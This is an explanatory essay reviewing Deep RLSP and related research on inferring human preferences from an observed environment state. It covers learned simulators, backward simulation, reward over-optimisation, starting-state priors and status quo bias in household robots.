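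*Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) runs models of physical fields, such as the density of a fluid, forwards and backwards for 99 steps. Errors accumulate in both directions. To detect them, the model simulates backwards and then forwards again, and the distance between its starting and final states tracks the true error. Deep RLSP could do the same with its exact simulator by replaying the reconstructed actions and checking whether they lead back to s_0. This would identify bad pasts but wouldn't supply better ones.

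The closest counterpart to Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model comes from research on explaining AI agents' behavior. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a "reverse world model" on an agent's experience in reverse order. They used it to show people how the world would have had to look for the agent to act as expected. In a study with 70 participants, those who saw these images were right 65% of the time about why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee, compared with 27% for the others.

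Singh and colleagues do not cite Deep RLSP or use their model to infer rewards. They also warn that the model's predictions depend on which situations the agent met in training. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) uses backward prediction only to improve a forward model during training. None of this work tests whether a model can produce a long and plausible past for a complicated body whose actions nobody recorded, which is what Deep RLSP needs most.

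### Doing without the simulator

Lindner and colleagues tried to replace the simulator with a network that learned the forward dynamics from the initial data and, separately, with a recurrent state-space model, which summarises past observations in a compact internal state and learns how that state changes. In both cases, Deep RLSP found a reward and a policy that worked inside the learned model but not in the actual environment.

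Deep RLSP's learned simulator was trained on random movements but then had to predict skilled ones. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) found a similar problem after training a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. The model was accurate about towers on its original training data, but on games played by the new policy it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there really were. The policy had moved into situations that the training data covered poorly, where the model's errors made the policy's play look better than it was.

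Kieto's first policies won no real games. Better rewards and longer episodes raised the win rate to 34%, and further changes raised it to 70%. These figures are for one side of the game. The policy never won from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent also never won from that side when it played itself. One of the later changes, repeatedly retraining the model on the policy's newest real games, brought the predicted number of fallen towers to within 16% of the true number.

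This remedy might help with Deep RLSP's forward model, but a similar one failed elsewhere in the algorithm. When Lindner and colleagues updated the inverse dynamics model and the features with new data during training, performance did not improve and sometimes fell sharply, apparently because the features changed so much that the other networks lost what they had learned.

Kieto also used results from real games to decide which policy to keep, and found that no measurement inside the learned game showed when a policy was getting worse. Deep RLSP has no equivalent of a win, because it has to infer the reward.

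Learned simulators have become more useful for robots. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that training in them consistently improved robot policies, though not as much as training in the original simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, the policies completed 25% and 30% of the task, up from 10% before this training. *WoVR+* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a learned model and on a real robot across six combinations of task and policy.

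In these tests the researchers already knew the task, so errors in the model could affect only the policy, but in Deep RLSP such errors can also distort the inferred reward. If a learned model wrongly predicts that vases survive being knocked over, an intact vase is not evidence that Alice was careful.

### A reward that works only when optimised weakly

Deep RLSP produces both a reward and a policy, and for the balancing and jumping skills the policy was better than the reward. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies to maximize the finished reward, the jumping cheetah moved very erratically, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. They attribute the difference to the amount of training. Deep RLSP trains the cheetah's policy for only 10,000 time steps after each change to θ, while the new policies generally trained for two million.

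When the reward is a weighted sum of features, optimising it can easily produce behaviour more extreme than the snapshot shows. Suppose the cheetah in the snapshot is tilted forward by 60 degrees, tilt is one of the features, and the partly trained policy manages only 40 degrees. The gradient raises the weight on tilt, and the policy gets closer to 60. But the reward keeps rising beyond 60, so a policy that optimises it fully may tip the cheetah over. If the policy had overshot while θ was still changing, the gradient would have lowered the weight. A weakly trained policy may never get that far, in which case the algorithm never learns a reward that discourages flipping.

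Lindner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their preliminary experiments, in which more policy training after each change to θ reduced the gap. That version needed too much computing power to evaluate fully, and even the standard version needs more than ordinary imitation learning.

These results make it hard to call θ a description of what the user wants, because a robot that earned more reward under such a description would serve the user better. For these skills, θ worked more like a training signal for one particular policy, and only the policy captured some of what Deep RLSP had learned about balancing. A robot with a different body from the user's could not copy that policy and would have to rely on the reward.

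The results on the running tasks are more encouraging, because the published scores come from policies trained for a long time on the finished reward. But running is forgiving, because it has no failure equivalent to tipping over.

### Where the past began

Deep RLSP's inverse models don't use information about where Alice started, which can change the explanation of where she is now. To use it, they would have to be trained only on trajectories of the right length from the right starting states. Lindner and colleagues trained them on more varied data, which better prepared them for the states encountered in use and made the exact horizon less important.

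Deep RLSP may wrongly infer that nothing happened before the observed state. In their blog post, Lindner and colleagues describe walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. We can infer that someone put a lot of effort into it because we know that cards do not start out stacked. Without this knowledge, the algorithm could infer that the house was already standing at the start and that its owner's policy is to do nothing. The cards then stay in place in both the backward and the forward simulations, so the feature counts match and the gradient is zero.

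Lindner and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their experiments, but their running tasks were unlikely to reveal it because a cheetah in mid-run cannot have been standing still.

They did test a way of putting some information about the start back in. It gives each backward trajectory a weight equal to the cosine similarity between the state it reaches, s_-T, and a known example of a starting state, ŝ:

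weight = (s_-T · ŝ) / (|s_-T| |ŝ|).

The weight is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight is only a rough substitute for the probability of starting in a given state. For example, it ignores magnitude, so doubling every number in a state doesn't change it.

The weighting did not change the gridworld results and had no consistent effect on the robots. Average scores, each taken over three runs, rose in nine of the fifteen comparisons and fell in six. On the pendulum with 10 snapshots, the score rose from 335 to 667, probably because two runs succeeded instead of one. With 50 snapshots, it fell from 339 to 5. On the version of the hopper that penalizes falling, the score with 10 snapshots fell from 2,998 to 1,544.

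Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, treat the start more carefully. They build on RLSP, but their aim is to model how people guess someone's goal g from a snapshot. They calculate

p(s_0 | g) = Σ p(start) p(path | start, g) / length, over every path to g that passes through s_0.

Dividing by the length of the path reflects the paper's assumption that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along it. The factor p(start) gives almost no weight to a past in which nothing happened if the snapshot shows something very unlikely to have been there from the beginning, such as a house of cards.

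Chandra and colleagues estimate the sum with a technique from computer graphics, in which a program traces light backwards from the camera to its source. Their algorithm extends a path backwards from the snapshot, favouring earlier states from which a person pursuing g would probably have moved to the current one. At each step it randomly stops or continues, so the path has no fixed horizon, and it adjusts the weights so that neither choice biases the result.

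Chandra and colleagues' method is far more efficient than simulating people from the door and rejecting every path that misses the snapshot. Lopez-Brau and colleagues needed more than 300,000 samples per goal to do that in a seven-by-seven grid, while Chandra and colleagues get comparable results with 10. In a harder test, someone has to leave the room while spelling a word with six letter blocks, and the algorithm infers which blocks they touched. The older method sometimes produced no usable path in 1,000 samples, while 10 samples from the new one gave answers close to those of human participants.

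Chandra and colleagues criticise RLSP as highly sensitive to the horizon. The 2019 horizon tests support this criticism for tasks such as picking apples, but less so for prohibitions.

Their algorithm has to check every possible goal on a list and needs a model of how a person would pursue each one, so it does not replace Deep RLSP, which searches over reward weights and produces a policy that can control a robot. But the comparison shows that an algorithm can simulate backwards and still use information about the starting state.

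### What the method assumes about people

Deep RLSP assumes that one person shaped the environment. In a real home, several people shape it, and each limits what the others can achieve. If one flatmate wants the thermostat at 18 degrees and another wants it at 22, they may settle on 20. An algorithm that assumes a single user would infer that somebody likes 20 degrees. Lindner and colleagues expect that environments shared by several people will require new algorithms.

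Deep RLSP assumes that people usually get what they want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like the room to be. A model that included Bob's other work could explain why he left the mess, but it still couldn't predict how tidy the room would be if he had a free afternoon.

Deep RLSP also assumes, as RLSP does, that the user's plan ends when the robot arrives. If the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, it might infer that she wants her belongings kept in boxes. Chandra and colleagues avoid this mistake by allowing the snapshot to come from the middle of a plan, provided that the real goal is on their list of candidate goals.

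People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from watching such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good as the best ones on average, it can identify her preferred action but not how she values the alternatives. For example, someone who always orders tea may dislike everything else on the menu or like it all equally.

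The observer can do better if the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of the rewards approach the true values. The observer can then infer how much she values each option from how often she picks it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the observer's errors can grow more slowly than the number of observations.

These results make a single snapshot look less informative. The observer in their model sees a long sequence of actions, but Deep RLSP is given none, so it cannot distinguish an Alice who has settled into her home from one who is still deciding where the plates should go. The results also do not cover changing preferences, because the true reward stays fixed while the person learns about it.

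Some preferences leave no trace because nobody had to act on them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

### The pull of the status quo

The method assumes that Alice has already arranged the world to suit herself, so the reward it infers tends to be very high in the observed state. A robot that starts in that state and follows only this reward will often do nothing. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" and argues that the robot will usually need other information about what people want before it makes changes.

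In the gridworlds, the robot also gets an instruction such as "go to the purple door", and someone has to decide how much weight to give it against the inferred reward. When Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP there, they raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had deliberately chosen instructions that led to bad behaviour. A robot in a real home would not be told whether its instructions were bad, so it could not set the weight this way.

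Shah and colleagues suggest separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she maintained while doing it. The robot would keep the conditions, such as not breaking vases, and replace Alice's task with its own. If several people had used the room, the conditions they all respected might be easier to distinguish from their individual tasks. The robot could also ask Alice for clarification when her instructions seem to conflict with the state of the room.

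In the dissertation, Shah proposes treating what the robot infers from the room as a prior belief, which it updates as it interacts with Alice. Suppose the robot infers odds of a thousand to one that she wants to keep a vase, but she then asks it to throw the vase away. If she is ten thousand times as likely to ask this when she wants it gone, the odds become ten to one for throwing it away. Bob's messy room would provide much weaker evidence, so a single request to tidy up could outweigh it.

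To use an inferred reward as a prior, a robot needs a measure of how uncertain the inference is. Deep RLSP returns one set of weights without such a measure, so its output cannot serve as a prior without further work. The algorithm of Chandra and colleagues does give a probability for each goal, but only for the goals on its list.

A bias towards the status quo matters less when the aim is to avoid side effects, which was the original reason for learning from the state of a room. Lindner and colleagues say Deep RLSP could be used for this too, but they tested for side effects only in the gridworlds, with hand-written features. The MuJoCo environments contained nothing for the robots to break.
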